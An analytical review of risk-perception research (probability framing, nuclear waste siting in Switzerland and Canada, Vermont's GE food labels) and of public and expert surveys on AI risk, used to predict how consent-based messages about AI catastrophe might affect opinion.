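The wording of a probability affects people's decisions even when the period stays the same. In 2000, Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a patient called Mr Jones from a mental hospital. Of those told that patients like him had a 20% chance of committing an act of violence, 21% refused to discharge him. Of those told that 20 out of every 100 patients like him would commit such an act, 41% refused. The researchers think the second wording made readers picture actual violent patients, whereas a percentage is abstract. Saying that AI has "a 10%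 chance" of killing everyone may therefore frighten people less than saying that it would do so in one out of ten possible futures. This is only a guess, because readers in the study could picture many different patients, but there is only one human species.

People's own estimates are just as sensitive to how a question is asked. When Fischhoff and MacGregor asked people directly how deadly influenza is, the average answer was 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. They told another group that 80 million people catch flu in a normal year and asked how many die. The average answer was 4,800 deaths, or 6 per 100,000 cases. The first estimate was more than sixty times the second, so answers to a poll that asks for the chance of an AI catastrophe in only one format may depend as much on the format as on what people believe.

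### When people do use numbers

Numbers can still correct mistaken beliefs. Johnson and colleagues cite a 1989 field experiment by F. Reed Johnson and Ann Fisher on radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Householders given quantitative information came to judge their risk more accurately than those given descriptions in words. Householders may find such numbers useful because they can measure the gas in their homes and pay to reduce it. But other researchers have found that what people do about radon may be only weakly related to their test results.

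Fischhoff found a similar benefit when he gave people one of two leaflets about an unnamed drug, in fact a contraceptive pill. The manufacturer had written one leaflet for doctors and the other for patients. Readers of the doctors' version estimated that 1 in 2,000 users would die, whereas readers of the patients' version, which included typical death rates, estimated 1 in 40,000. But readers of the patients' version also thought the drug multiplied the risk of dying from blood clots by 5.1, compared with 2.5 for readers of the doctors' version.

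Hearing a number can also influence people's guesses about something else. Lichtenstein, Slovic and their colleagues asked people to estimate how many Americans die each year from each of 40 causes. Some people were first told that 50,000 die in road accidents, and others that 1,000 die from electrocution. Those who heard the smaller number gave lower estimates for most causes, in some cases by a factor of five. The number probably has to be relevant. When Klein and colleagues asked people to predict sales of a phone called either the P97 or the P17, the number in the name made almost no difference to their predictions. Someone with no opinion about AI risk might therefore give an estimate closer to 10% after hearing an expert give that figure, but this doesn't mean she would become angrier or want more regulation.

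A low probability that is meant to reassure people can alarm them instead. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who argues that buried nuclear waste is safe by going through each way it could escape and showing that each is very unlikely. His listeners come away thinking they hadn't realised so many things could go wrong. People tend to judge an event as likely if they can easily imagine it, and the engineer has just helped them imagine these accidents. On the other hand, people may treat a small enough chance as zero, as many drivers did when they went without seat belts. The same low probability can therefore frighten people who focus on the disaster and reassure those who focus on the odds.

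### Getting the numbers right

Fischhoff (1995), in *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, looks back on twenty years of experts' attempts to explain risks to the public. He describes stages that each begin with the hope that "all we have to do" is one more thing. At first, experts think they only have to get the numbers right. They work quietly to make a technology safe, calculate that the remaining risk is small, and see nothing to discuss. If the risk later becomes a public issue, their silence makes it look as if they were hiding something.

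The experts then publish their numbers, find that few people understand them, and try to explain. Fischhoff thinks a good explanation concentrates on the few numbers that could change a decision. Jon Merz analysed an operation to clear a blocked artery in the neck and found that only a few of its many possible side effects should make a practical difference to a patient's choice. Doctors should hide nothing, but should above all make sure that patients understand those few.

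Next, experts use Starr's reasoning to persuade people, telling them that they already accept similar risks. Fischhoff objects, as in *Acceptable Risk*, that people never accept a risk apart from its benefits. Such comparisons also tend to annoy people. A manual for chemical plant managers that Sandman and Slovic helped write repeatedly warns, in capital letters, that using its own risk comparisons could severely damage the manager's credibility.

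The remaining stages are to show people that they benefit, to treat them with respect and to make them partners in the decision. Partnership is the closest to consent, and Fischhoff wants experts to involve people early, while their concerns can still affect the analysis. He thinks people still need the numbers, because each stage builds on the earlier ones and politeness can't make up for a bad message. He calls his history speculative, and it draws on experience without testing whether partnership works better than explanation.

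Fischhoff also argues that disputes about risk are often really about how people have been treated. Residents who feel that a company has treated them badly find that resentment has no legal standing but a complaint about risk does, so they complain about the risk. This is similar to Otway and Thomas's view of public fights over risk, and it suggests another reading of the solvent experiment. Some readers may have rated the spill as more serious to express disapproval of the official, without believing that their water was any more dangerous. The results fit this reading, since the official's bad conduct raised readers' ratings of the risk but did not make them reliably more willing to spend $500 on testing their water. But that was a single question about an imaginary $500, and it could easily have missed a small increase in real fear.

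## Field cases: nuclear power, waste sites and food labels

None of the readers in the solvent experiment had to live near the leaking tank. People who live near reactors and waste sites have more to lose, as do shoppers who worry about what is in their food. Their reactions are more realistic evidence of how much having a say matters, but causes are harder to identify outside an experiment because many things change at once.

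### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The reactor lost cooling water and part of its core melted. Nobody died at the time, and in his 1987 article in *Science* Slovic expected few if any later deaths from cancer. Yet he thought no other accident in American history had cost society so much. It nearly ruined the company that owned the plant, and it led to stricter regulation, less use of reactors worldwide and more reliance on expensive alternatives.

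Slovic's explanation, which fits the student ratings, is that people took the accident as a warning. A train crash can kill dozens without changing people's opinion of railways, because they know how trains work and roughly how often they crash. But even a small reactor accident can make people think nobody has the technology under control.

This can be a sensible inference. Suppose engineers estimate that a serious accident will happen about once in 10,000 years of running a reactor, and one happens after the world's reactors have run for a combined 500 years. If the engineers were right, there was only about a 5% chance of an accident so soon. Someone who now suspects that they were too optimistic is reasoning well, even if the accident hurt nobody.

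Slovic's account does not depend on consent. Many people living near the plant had never agreed to it, either before or after the accident in March 1979, but the accident changed how safe they thought the reactor was. The accident may also get too much of the blame for the industry's decline, because American utilities had been cancelling reactor orders since the mid-1970s, as building costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had forecast.

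### Paying the neighbours

Waste sites provide better evidence about consent because officials have sometimes asked the neighbours first. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) describes surveys of Swiss residents whose communities were possible sites for a radioactive waste repository. The researchers asked people whether they would accept the repository, then asked whether they would accept it if residents were compensated.

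According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post about the research, support fell when residents were offered money, from 50.8% to 24.6% among 305 residents in one survey and from 41.0% to 27.4% among 206 in the other. On balance, about 80 people in the first survey and 28 in the second had agreed without payment but refused once it was offered. The amount made no difference, although offers went as high as $8,700 a person.

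Frey and Oberholzer-Gee build on an argument by Richard Titmuss, who claimed in 1970 that paying blood donors undermines their sense of civic duty. Economists such as Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow had assumed that a payment would add to people's existing altruism. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that it can replace that altruism instead. A woman may accept the repository because the waste has to go somewhere and her town is a suitable place. When someone offers her money, she starts to think of it as a deal and decides it is a bad one.

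Residents may also have said no in the hope of a better offer, but then larger payments should have won some of them over. The offer could also have made the repository sound more dangerous. Few residents said so when the researchers asked, though people may draw that conclusion without noticing it.

Asking the same people twice may have encouraged some of them to change their answer. Simora, Frondel and Vance, in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, avoided this problem by asking each person only once, in a large randomised experiment in Germany. Offering money to the community had no effect on whether people accepted a new power line, and offering it to them personally made them less likely to accept one.

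These results fit poorly with Starr's view that people tolerate more risk when they get more benefit. They also fit poorly with Fischhoff's criterion, because compensation makes it more likely that every neighbour benefits overall, yet fewer neighbours agreed when it was offered. They are weaker evidence about consent, because the researchers asked for people's agreement in both versions of the Swiss question. To test how people respond when nobody asks for their agreement, the researchers would have needed a third version in which the government had already decided.

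### Canada's search for a willing host

Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), funded by the operators of the country's nuclear power stations, sought a community willing to host a repository that would hold about six million bundles of used fuel more than 500 metres underground. Twenty-two communities expressed interest when the search began in 2010, according to CTV News' *Northern Ont. community votes in favour hosting nuclear waste site*. Eleven reached the second phase of assessment, and two areas were left by the end of 2019, according to World Nuclear News' *Canadian town declares willingness to host repository*. One was the Revell site in northwestern Ontario, 43 km from the town of Ignace and 21 km from the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, an Indigenous community. The other was in South Bruce, a municipality near Lake Huron.

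All three communities voted in 2024. In Ignace, where residents aged 16 and over could vote, about 77% of voters were in favour, and the council then agreed unanimously. The South Bruce vote was much closer. Sarnia News Today (2024) reported that 51.2% voted yes, a margin of 78 votes. Wabigoon Lake held its referendum in November, and its chief told NWOnewswatch that it had produced "an overwhelming mandate" to continue. On 28 November the NWMO chose the Revell site, ending a process of nearly 15 years that the American Nuclear Society's *Canada lands on spent fuel repository site* calls "consent-based".

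Because the towns volunteered, their willingness to take nuclear waste doesn't show that asking people first makes them accept it. Suppose support for a repository ranges evenly from 10% to 60% across 1,000 towns. If the 22 most supportive towns volunteer, support in each is already close to 59% or higher before anyone holds a meeting. A search like this ends with a willing town even if being asked changes nobody's mind. Starr's skiing figures were similarly selective, since they covered only people who were willing to ski.

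The process may still have persuaded some residents. Ignace spent 14 years learning about the project, and people who know they can refuse may listen more calmly. To find out, researchers would have to poll the same town before and after it received the right to refuse, and compare it with a similar town that never did. They would also have to account for the benefits, because residents who voted yes may have been voting partly for the investment. The NWMO is spending 50 million Canadian dollars on a centre of expertise in Ignace, according to World Nuclear News' *NWMO reveals design for Centre of Expertise* (2026). This doesn't contradict the Swiss survey, because the money is for a building for the town rather than payments to each resident.

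What each community agreed to also matters. Wabigoon Lake said that its vote "does not signify approval of the project", only a willingness to proceed to detailed environmental and technical studies under "a rigorous regulatory process". In June 2026, after the vote, federal ministers moved to speed up that process by beginning steps to list the repository under the Building Canada Act, a law for projects in the national interest. They said in their announcement, reprinted in nuclear-news' *Canada Initiates Process to List Major [Nuclear] Projects* (2026), that listing would shift the regulatory focus from "whether" the project should proceed to "how".

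Nuclear Waste Watch, a group that opposes the plan, argues that listing would guarantee approval and that the official notice leaves long-distance transport and long-term safety out of any review (nuclear-news, *Designating Nuclear Waste Management Organization’s Deep Geological Repository*, 2026). The government says it will protect the environment and uphold Indigenous rights. A separate bill, C-39, would change how Canada reviews nuclear projects in general. It passed its second reading on 8 October by 296 votes to 26 but is not yet law (NetNewsLedger, *Bill C-39 Fact Check*, 2026).

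On 5 November 2026 the government was still seeking the listing and had extended the deadline for public comments from 26 October to 15 January, according to *Full vetting on waste plan urged* in the Fort Frances Times. If the listing goes ahead, Wabigoon Lake may get a less full review than the one it voted for. That would weaken the community's consent even if the repository is just as safe.

Many other First Nations and municipalities in the region object to the project, particularly to moving the waste by road or rail. The NWMO replies that Canada has never had an accident while transporting nuclear waste. Whatever the danger, the NWMO asked the host communities to agree, but not every town along the route, so people on the route are in much the same position as neighbours of a plant who were never consulted about it.

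Not every community near a Canadian waste site gets a veto. The Kebaowek First Nation challenged the approval of a low-level waste facility at Chalk River, a nuclear research site. It relied on the United Nations declaration on Indigenous rights, which includes free, prior and informed consent. The Federal Court of Appeal dismissed the challenge and held that the nuclear regulator did not have to apply the declaration, according to *Kebaowek* (2026), a summary by the law firm Torys. The duty to consult still applies, but a project can be approved even if the people consulted object.

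### Vermont's labels

Food labels give a say to each shopper rather than to a town. On 1 July 2016, Vermont began requiring companies to label food produced with genetic engineering. According to the Institute of Food Technologists (IFT), the rule was in force for only 27 days before a federal law replaced it, but the labels stayed on many packets for months. Critics of such laws had feared that shoppers would read the label as a warning.

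Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, found the opposite. They combined 7,871 survey responses from Vermont and the rest of the United States, collected before and after the labels appeared. On a five-point scale, average opposition fell from 3.85 to 3.62 in Vermont and rose from 3.23 to 3.27 elsewhere. The gap between Vermont and the other states shrank by 0.28 points. The study used a method called difference-in-differences, which treats the change in the other states as an estimate of how opposition in Vermont would have changed without labels.

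On that simple comparison, opposition was about 7% lower than it would otherwise have been. Kolodinsky and Lusk report 19% in their summary. That figure comes from a model that also allows Vermont and the other states to follow separate trends over time, which raises the estimated effect to 0.59 points. They divide this by 3.08, the average the model predicts for Vermont after labelling. Dividing by 3.67, the average it implies for Vermont without labels, gives 16%. These percentages measure the estimated reduction in average opposition, not the share of opponents who changed their minds.

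The averages for the separate surveys make the effect look less secure.

| Survey | Vermont, opposition | Other states, concern | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| *Labels appear, July 2016* | | | |
| November 2016 | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

Most of the drop came between March and November 2016. By March 2017 the gap was almost the same as in March 2014 and wider than in March 2015. The labels may have reassured people for a few months, or opposition may have been unusually high just before the law took effect and would have fallen back anyway. The model with separate trends gives a larger effect because it assumes the rise before July 2016 would have continued, and that rise depends heavily on a single survey.

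The two groups also answered different questions. Interviewers phoned Vermonters and asked whether they supported or opposed genetically modified ingredients in the food supply, which is close to asking what they would accept. People elsewhere reported in an online survey how concerned they were about a health hazard in the food they would eat over the next two weeks, which is closer to perceived risk. Kolodinsky and Lusk reply that a constant difference between the questions cancels out when they compare changes over time. That is correct, but the difference may not be constant. News about food companies, for example, could change people's support without changing their concern.

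If the labels did reduce opposition, one explanation is that they restored choice. A shopper who reads the label can put the packet back, so she no longer runs the risk without knowing it. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels may give people "a sense of control", though a label mostly offers choice, since it does nothing for someone who has already eaten the food. Vermonters already had some choice before 2016, because American rules kept genetically engineered ingredients out of organic food.

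Kolodinsky and Lusk say they can't tell whether the labels worked through control, trust or something else. In a Purdue University press release by Wallheimer, Lusk imagines a shopper who sees the label on a brand she likes and decides that if the company is happy with the ingredients, she is too. Her perceived risk falls for a reason unrelated to choice. People may also trust companies more when they disclose what they are selling, even if the law forced them to. A survey of hospital patients could help separate these explanations. If a label on meals that patients can't refuse made them less opposed to genetic engineering, choice would not be the reason.

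### When nobody can opt out

Ignace could have voted no, and a shopper in Vermont could buy another brand. Nobody has a similar way to refuse the risk that an advanced AI system escapes its makers' control and harms people everywhere. The NWMO needed only one site, so it could leave unwilling towns alone, but a risk that falls on everyone cannot be confined to people who accept it. Even if one government held a national vote, people in other countries would still be exposed without a say.

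A label saying that a chatbot wrote an article lets a reader avoid the article, but it doesn't make her any safer from a system that somebody else builds. So if Vermont's labels worked by restoring choice, similar labels on AI products should do little to make people accept a risk of catastrophe. If the labels instead worked by increasing trust, more openness from AI companies might make people less opposed even though they still couldn't opt out. Compensation looks less promising, because if a government offered every citizen a share of AI profits in return for accepting the danger, some people who had been willing to accept it might change their minds, as the Swiss residents did.

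Slovic's account of Three Mile Island applies more easily to AI, because it doesn't depend on whether people could avoid the risk. An AI accident that killed nobody could still alarm the public if people took it as a sign that the developers did not understand their own systems.

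## Surveys: how people rate AI as a hazard

On Slovic's map, nuclear reactors were both dreaded and unfamiliar. If people see AI the same way, we would expect them to treat small AI accidents as warnings and to want strict regulation. But "AI" can mean a chatbot that drafts an email or a machine that might kill everyone, and anyone rating it has to decide which one to think about.

### AI on a list of digital threats

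Two surveys that included AI on a list of hazards treated it as a computing problem. WeLiveSecurity (2017), a security company's blog, described a 15-hazard questionnaire that grouped AI with hackers and network failures, separately from nuclear power and motor vehicle accidents. *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) compared AI only with other digital hazards.

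Carbone and colleagues recruited 300 Italian workers in April 2025, about half of them in information technology. Participants rated how risky seven hazards were on a scale from 1 to 7, then rated each hazard on nine traits. The researchers averaged five traits into a dread score and the other four into an unknown risk score, following the two factors on Slovic's map.

| Hazard | Perceived risk | Dread | Unknown risk |
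|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of passwords and card details | 6.3 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Identity theft | 6.3 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Malware | 6.3 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Phishing | 6.1 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.4 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Generative AI | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Internet browsing | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.2 |

Generative AI had by far the highest score for unknown risk, even among the participants who knew most about cybersecurity. Yet participants rated it less risky than every other item except internet browsing. Carbone and colleagues place AI in the high-dread, high-unknown quarter of their map, where Slovic had put nuclear reactors. The resemblance is weak, because AI's dread score is only just above the middle of the scale and about the same as that of phishing emails. AI's position might also change on a list with a wider range of hazards, such as nerve gas and bicycles.

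Before rating AI, participants read that it meant programs that generate text, images or videos, such as ChatGPT and Gemini. They were therefore rating a tool, while most of the other hazards were crimes, so it is unsurprising that they rated AI as less risky than a thief having their bank password. We can infer little from these ratings about how they would rate an AI catastrophe.

Participants in this study rated whether they thought people take on each risk voluntarily and whether its harmful effects are controllable. But the study averaged both ratings into the dread score, along with ratings of how many people are exposed, how terrifying the risk is and whether it is fatal, so the score can't show which of these mattered. Someone who gave AI a 2 for involuntariness and a 5 for everything else would get a dread score of 4.4, as would someone who gave it a 6 for involuntariness and a 4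 for everything else.

Participants who dreaded generative AI more also judged it riskier, with a correlation of 0.47. This is well above the average correlation of 0.19 that Slovic and colleagues found for dread within a single hazard, partly because a score based on five ratings contains less noise than a single rating. Carbone and colleagues offer their raw data on request, so another researcher could check whether the people who saw AI as involuntary also saw it as risky.

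### Seventy-one things AI might do

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked about 71 specific statements on what AI might do or become within ten years, which avoided the vagueness of asking about "AI" in general. Their 1,100 respondents came from an online panel and roughly matched the German population in age, gender and education. Each person judged 15 randomly chosen statements, so about 230 people judged each one.

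Respondents rated how likely each development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative if it happened. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, with 0 as neutral. The table shows some of the averages.

| In ten years, AI ... | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Overall evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
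| is misused by criminals | 68 | 68 | −27 | −66 |
| supervises our private life | 56 | 67 | −28 | −51 |
| administers justice in legal matters | −29 | 65 | −26 | −43 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | 57 | −24 | −46 |
| independently writes news | 56 | 50 | −4 | −23 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | 42 | −29 | −43 |
| determines the construction and infrastructure of our cities | 22 | 14 | 20 | 8 |
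| supports me as a helper in my tasks | 39 | 2 | 29 | 18 |

On average, respondents rated the destruction of humanity as less of a personal risk than AI that writes the news. They also gave it a higher benefit score than AI that makes valuable art for sale, which scored −38. Some people presumably rated the risk of extinction as low because they didn't expect it to happen. Others may have been answering quickly. Respondents gave five ratings for each of 15 statements, or 75 in total, and the median respondent finished the whole survey in 9.8 minutes, which is less than eight seconds per rating. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that the method captures quick impressions. That is reasonable for learning which uses of AI people like, but the method is poorly suited to measuring how they weigh a catastrophe.

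The researchers then used perceived risk and benefit together to predict the overall evaluation of a statement. The weights were −0.504 for risk and +0.710 for benefit, so a statement that people rated ten points riskier got an evaluation about five points lower, and one they rated ten points more useful got an evaluation about seven points higher. For AI that destroys humanity, the risk contributes about −21 points and the lack of benefit another −21, for a total close to the actual evaluation of −43.

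Together, risk and benefit explained 96.4% of the variation in the evaluations. Sjöberg's objection to the early psychometric studies applies here too, because this is variation between the averages for 71 statements. The weight of benefit may also be inflated, because "useful" and "positive" mean nearly the same thing to someone answering quickly. The two ratings correlated at 0.90.

People's estimates of how likely a development was had almost no correlation with their evaluations of it (0.05). This isn't good evidence of probability neglect, because people were asked to assume that the development had come true, which made it sensible to ignore the likelihood.

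Brauner and colleagues did not ask whether people would be exposed to each development by choice or could protect themselves from it. Their closest measure of perceived control was a short test of general self-efficacy, a person's confidence in handling difficulties. Scores on this test had no reliable relationship with how risky people thought AI was. But someone may feel able to cope with most problems and still not know what to do about an AI system that nobody can control.

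Respondents strongly disliked AI that watches their private life but mildly approved of AI that plans their city, although nobody can easily opt out of either. So a lack of choice was not enough to make them dislike a use of AI. The comparison is rough, since the two uses also differ in other ways, including how useful people thought they were.

When Brauner and colleagues asked what AI governance should focus on, 45.3% of respondents chose human control and supervision, compared with 13.0% for transparency. That answer concerns human control over machines rather than respondents' control over what happens to them. A British survey by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, which Brauner and colleagues discuss, is more relevant to personal control. Its participants felt powerless over the development of AI, which they thought governments and companies were steering.

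### Experts and Chinese respondents

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, the same team (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared how 119 academics who work on AI and the 1,100 members of the public rated the 71 statements. For this comparison they averaged each person's ratings and looked at differences between people, so the public's weights in the table differ from those above.

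| | German public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average perceived risk | 35 | 19 |
| Average perceived benefit | −5 | 15 |
| Average overall evaluation | −20 | −4 |
| Weight of risk in the evaluation | −0.361 | −0.195 |
| Weight of benefit in the evaluation | +0.703 | +0.623 |
| Likelihood that AI can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | −24 |
| Likelihood that AI destroys humanity | −20 | −76 |

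The experts saw less risk in AI than the public did, and risk counted less in their overall evaluation of it. Benefit had about twice the weight of risk for the public and about three times for the experts. This resembles the gap between the League members and the experts over nuclear power. However, the experts who rated nuclear power had death statistics to go by, which AI experts lack, so the gap over AI is not evidence that the public is mistaken.

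The expert sample is also small and informal. The researchers emailed about 450 people and asked them to pass the invitation on. Most participants worked in Germany, and 11 said they had only basic knowledge of AI. Only about 25 experts judged each statement. Their rating of −76 for the destruction of humanity could be consistent with the AI Impacts surveys' medians of 5% and 10%, because someone who puts the chance at 5% over a much longer period could also answer that it will not happen in the next ten years.

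Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, compared 52 people from Germany with 60 from China. The Chinese participants rated AI much more positively, averaging about 20, compared with −12 for the Germans. They also gave risk and benefit nearly equal weight (−0.463 for risk and +0.484 for benefit), whereas the Germans gave benefit about twice the weight of risk (−0.337 for risk and +0.715 for benefit). The Chinese participants' evaluations therefore depended more on risk even though they liked AI more, so people can apparently be optimistic about a technology and still care about its dangers.

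These figures are much less reliable than those from the large German sample. The researchers recruited participants through their own social networks, and most participants were young and well educated. About a dozen people in each country judged each statement. All of the roughly eleven Germans who judged AI that "knows my secrets" gave it the lowest possible evaluation. Neither the comparison with experts nor the comparison with China included ratings of voluntariness or personal control.

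### Using AI and being exposed to it

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and most of them could stop, but stopping would protect them only from the chatbot's own mistakes. If a future system escaped its makers' control, people who used chatbots every day would be in no more danger than people who had never used one.

Many harms from AI fall between a chatbot's mistakes and a catastrophe because they come from other people's use of it. A pensioner who avoids chatbots can still get a call from a fraudster who has used AI to copy his grandson's voice. He did not choose that risk, but he has some control over it, since he can hang up and ring his grandson.

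*What concerns people about AI?*, a report by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, describes an October 2025 survey in which 403 Americans recruited online rated their concern about 16 possible problems. The top three concerns were misinformation, scams and manipulation, and authoritarian control, followed by job loss. Superintelligence was on the list but did not reach the top four. The top three all involve somebody else using AI against people who have not agreed to it. Involuntary exposure is therefore already part of what people dislike about AI, but they mostly associate it with liars, criminals and governments.

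Participants in the same survey worried more about society than about themselves. Before reading about the 16 problems, 55% expressed high concern about AI's effects on society, but only 35% about its effects on their own lives. Comparing each person's two answers, Travis M. found that 43% were more concerned for society and 2.4% for themselves.

People may worry more about what AI does to society than to themselves because they feel in charge of the AI they use and powerless over what it does to the country. But optimism could produce the same gap even if choice played no part, because people tend to think that misfortune will happen to somebody else, whatever the danger. Carbone and colleagues' participants thought they were less at risk from cybersecurity threats than others of the same age and expertise, and those who worked in information technology were especially confident.

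When a pollster asks about "AI", a typical respondent probably thinks of a chatbot or an everyday harm such as a scam. Brauner and colleagues cite an American survey by Elsey and Moss in which most people worried more about losing jobs than about extinction. The definition shown to the Italian participants named ChatGPT. Few people are likely to be rating a catastrophe to which everyone is exposed unless the question specifies one.

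This matters more because perceived benefit weighs heavily in people's overall evaluations of AI. Suppose a chatbot saves a woman an hour a day, and she raises her rating of AI's usefulness by 20 points. With the weights for the 71 statements, her overall evaluation would rise by about 14 points, enough to cancel the effect of a 28-point increase in perceived risk. Her perceived risk might also fall, since Efendic and colleagues found that people who learn of a technology's benefits come to think it less dangerous. Gabbiadini et al. (2024) likewise found that AI's perceived social risk and social value work against each other. The weights come from correlations, so they don't prove that a useful chatbot would change her mind in this way.

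If it did, she would be counting the benefit of one system against the danger of another. She could keep her chatbot and still want companies to stop building more powerful models. She can't express that view in a single rating of "AI", and a pollster who relied on that rating could easily mistake her satisfaction with a product for acceptance of the development of more powerful ones. Samuel drew the same distinction when she argued that using ChatGPT does not amount to consent.

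### Who should decide

Some pollsters have asked about advanced AI separately. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works to steer AI away from large-scale risks, surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It published the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), along with figures from other American polls that year. The table combines both sets of figures.

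| Opinion | Share of US adults | Pollster |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI should wait for proof that it is safe and controllable, or should never come | 64% | Future of Life Institute |
| The same about expert-level AI | 57% | Future of Life Institute |
| There should be an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until there is proof of safety | 64% | Future of Life Institute |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate the use of AI | 69% | Quinnipiac University, April |
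| Concerned that AI could concentrate power in technology companies | 74% | YouGov, March |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | Pew Research, April |
| Concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race | 37% | YouGov, March |

Only 5% of the institute's respondents wanted expert-level or superhuman AI developed "as quickly as possible", while 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. About as many wanted regulation "like pharmaceuticals with extensive testing before deployment". The sponsor has an interest in these results, and the wording probably helped produce them, since few people will say that a company should release something before anyone knows whether it is safe. The 64% also combines people who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe with people who never want it. The institute separated these groups for expert-level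 AI, and found that 40% wanted to wait and 17% never wanted it.

Asking about "advanced AI" seems to change what people think about. Among reasons for not developing it, the institute's respondents rated human extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power highest. In the Clearer Thinking survey from the same month, which began with AI in general, misinformation and scams topped the list. The surveys offered different options, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that people need a prompt before they rate AI as a catastrophic hazard.

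Demanding proof of safety is different from demanding consent. One person might be content if a panel of scientists certified a new model, while another would still want a referendum. Both would agree that superhuman AI should wait for proof that it is safe, so the poll would count them together. A pollster could tell them apart by asking whether a company should need public approval for a system that independent experts had already found safe.

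The institute asked who should determine the path of advanced AI. International scientific organisations came first, with national government agencies a very close second. About half of respondents favoured scientific organisations of some kind. This suggests that many people want to take the decision away from the companies and are happy to leave it to experts or officials. Leaving it to officials chosen by the public would satisfy some versions of the complaint that nobody asked the public.

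YouGov found that twice as many Americans were concerned about power concentrating in technology companies as about the end of the human race. This offers some support for messages about who holds power, and it fits Otway and Thomas's argument about the legitimacy of institutions. But people can worry about powerful companies because of prices, politics or privacy, without having considered whether those companies are exposing them to a risk of death.

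All of these polls predate the incidents involving AI agents that came to light from July 2026. They can serve as a baseline only for a later poll that repeats the same questions. A pollster who asked about expert-level AI in 2025 and superhuman AI in 2026 could find opposition rising from 57% to 64% even if nobody had changed their mind. Even when the questions match, a change of less than about three percentage points between random samples of 2,000 people each year could easily be due to chance.

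A clear rise in opposition could still have two explanations. People might have taken the incidents as a sign that AI is more dangerous than they had thought, as Slovic believed they did with nuclear power after Three Mile Island. Or they might have become angrier that companies were running such systems without asking anyone. Pollsters could distinguish these reactions by asking the same people, before and after an incident, how dangerous AI is and, separately, whether the public should have a say in its development.

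## Predictions for AI messages, and the tests so far

Opinion polls can show that people have become more worried about AI, but not how much a campaigner's wording had to do with it. Research on other hazards suggests some answers. If people react to AI as they did to reactors, smelters and chemical spills, a consent message should:

1. lower people's tolerance of the risk, and raise their demand for regulation, more than it raises their estimate of the chance of harm;
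2. have an effect that depends little on the size of any number given with it;
3. add little where people already dread the danger;
4. work less well on people who value AI and feel they chose it;
5. direct people's anger at the companies.

Some of these predictions have several studies behind them, and others are little more than plausible guesses.

### Where the predictions come from

The prediction about tolerance has the most evidence. Baird found that people living near a copper smelter tolerated its arsenic more if they regarded their exposure as voluntary, and Subramanian and Cropper's respondents gave extra weight to risks that are hard to avoid. Both findings concern tolerance. When researchers asked how large a risk seemed, involuntariness usually made little difference, and Nordgren and colleagues found that risks seemed larger to people who had chosen them. In the newspaper story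 about barrels of waste, an evasive official doubled the share of readers who expected to feel angry but hardly changed how risky they thought the waste was.

The direction of the effect is therefore fairly well established, but its size is not. In Subramanian and Cropper's model it was at most a factor of two, and Baird's survey can't separate cause from effect. A consent message may also slightly raise the estimated chance of harm if it makes the company sound reckless.

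It can be hard to tell which reaction changed more. Suppose a message raises public support for a pause in AI development from 60% to 65%, and the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 10%. Support has risen by a twelfth and the estimate has doubled, but the first is a share of people and the second is a probability. Researchers usually divide each change by the standard deviation of the answers, to compare it with how much people already disagreed.

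The prediction about numbers is much weaker. It relies on probability neglect and on the solvent experiment, in which readers' ratings barely changed when the spill was serious and the cancer risk was a hundred times higher. But one of the best-known experiments on probability neglect failed to replicate, and none of the experiments varied consent. If frightened people ignore probabilities anyway, a complaint about consent will not change how they treat the number. One result from the solvent experiment even suggests the opposite of the prediction, because readers judged the same official more harshly when the spill was worse.

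The same result counts against the prediction about dread. The argument for that prediction is that people who dread a hazard already tend to see it as uncontrollable and imposed, so a campaigner who points this out tells them nothing new. That is plausible for nuclear power, but the link between dread and these perceptions comes from average ratings of different hazards, which may not describe how one person thinks. The argument may also not apply to AI yet, since the Italian workers gave generative AI a dread score only just above the middle of the scale.

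For people who value AI, the evidence is better but mostly concerns everyday products. Perceived benefit had more weight than perceived risk in the German ratings, and residents near the smelter tolerated it more if they saw benefits in it. A man who chose his chatbot and likes it may dismiss the complaint that somebody forced AI on him. He has less reason to dismiss the same complaint about a future system that he has never used and can't avoid. Nordgren and colleagues' finding suggests that having chosen the chatbot might make its dangers seem larger to him, even as he tolerates them more.

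The prediction about anger is fairly safe, partly because accusing a company naturally directs anger at it. In a study by Rudski and colleagues, more participants felt outraged at a power line than at lightning when each caused the same burns. But Russell's complaint in New Delhi was mainly about governments, so the target of the anger probably depends on whom the speaker names. It is harder to predict whether the anger will turn into support for a law, because someone can be furious with a company and expect no better from the officials who would regulate it.

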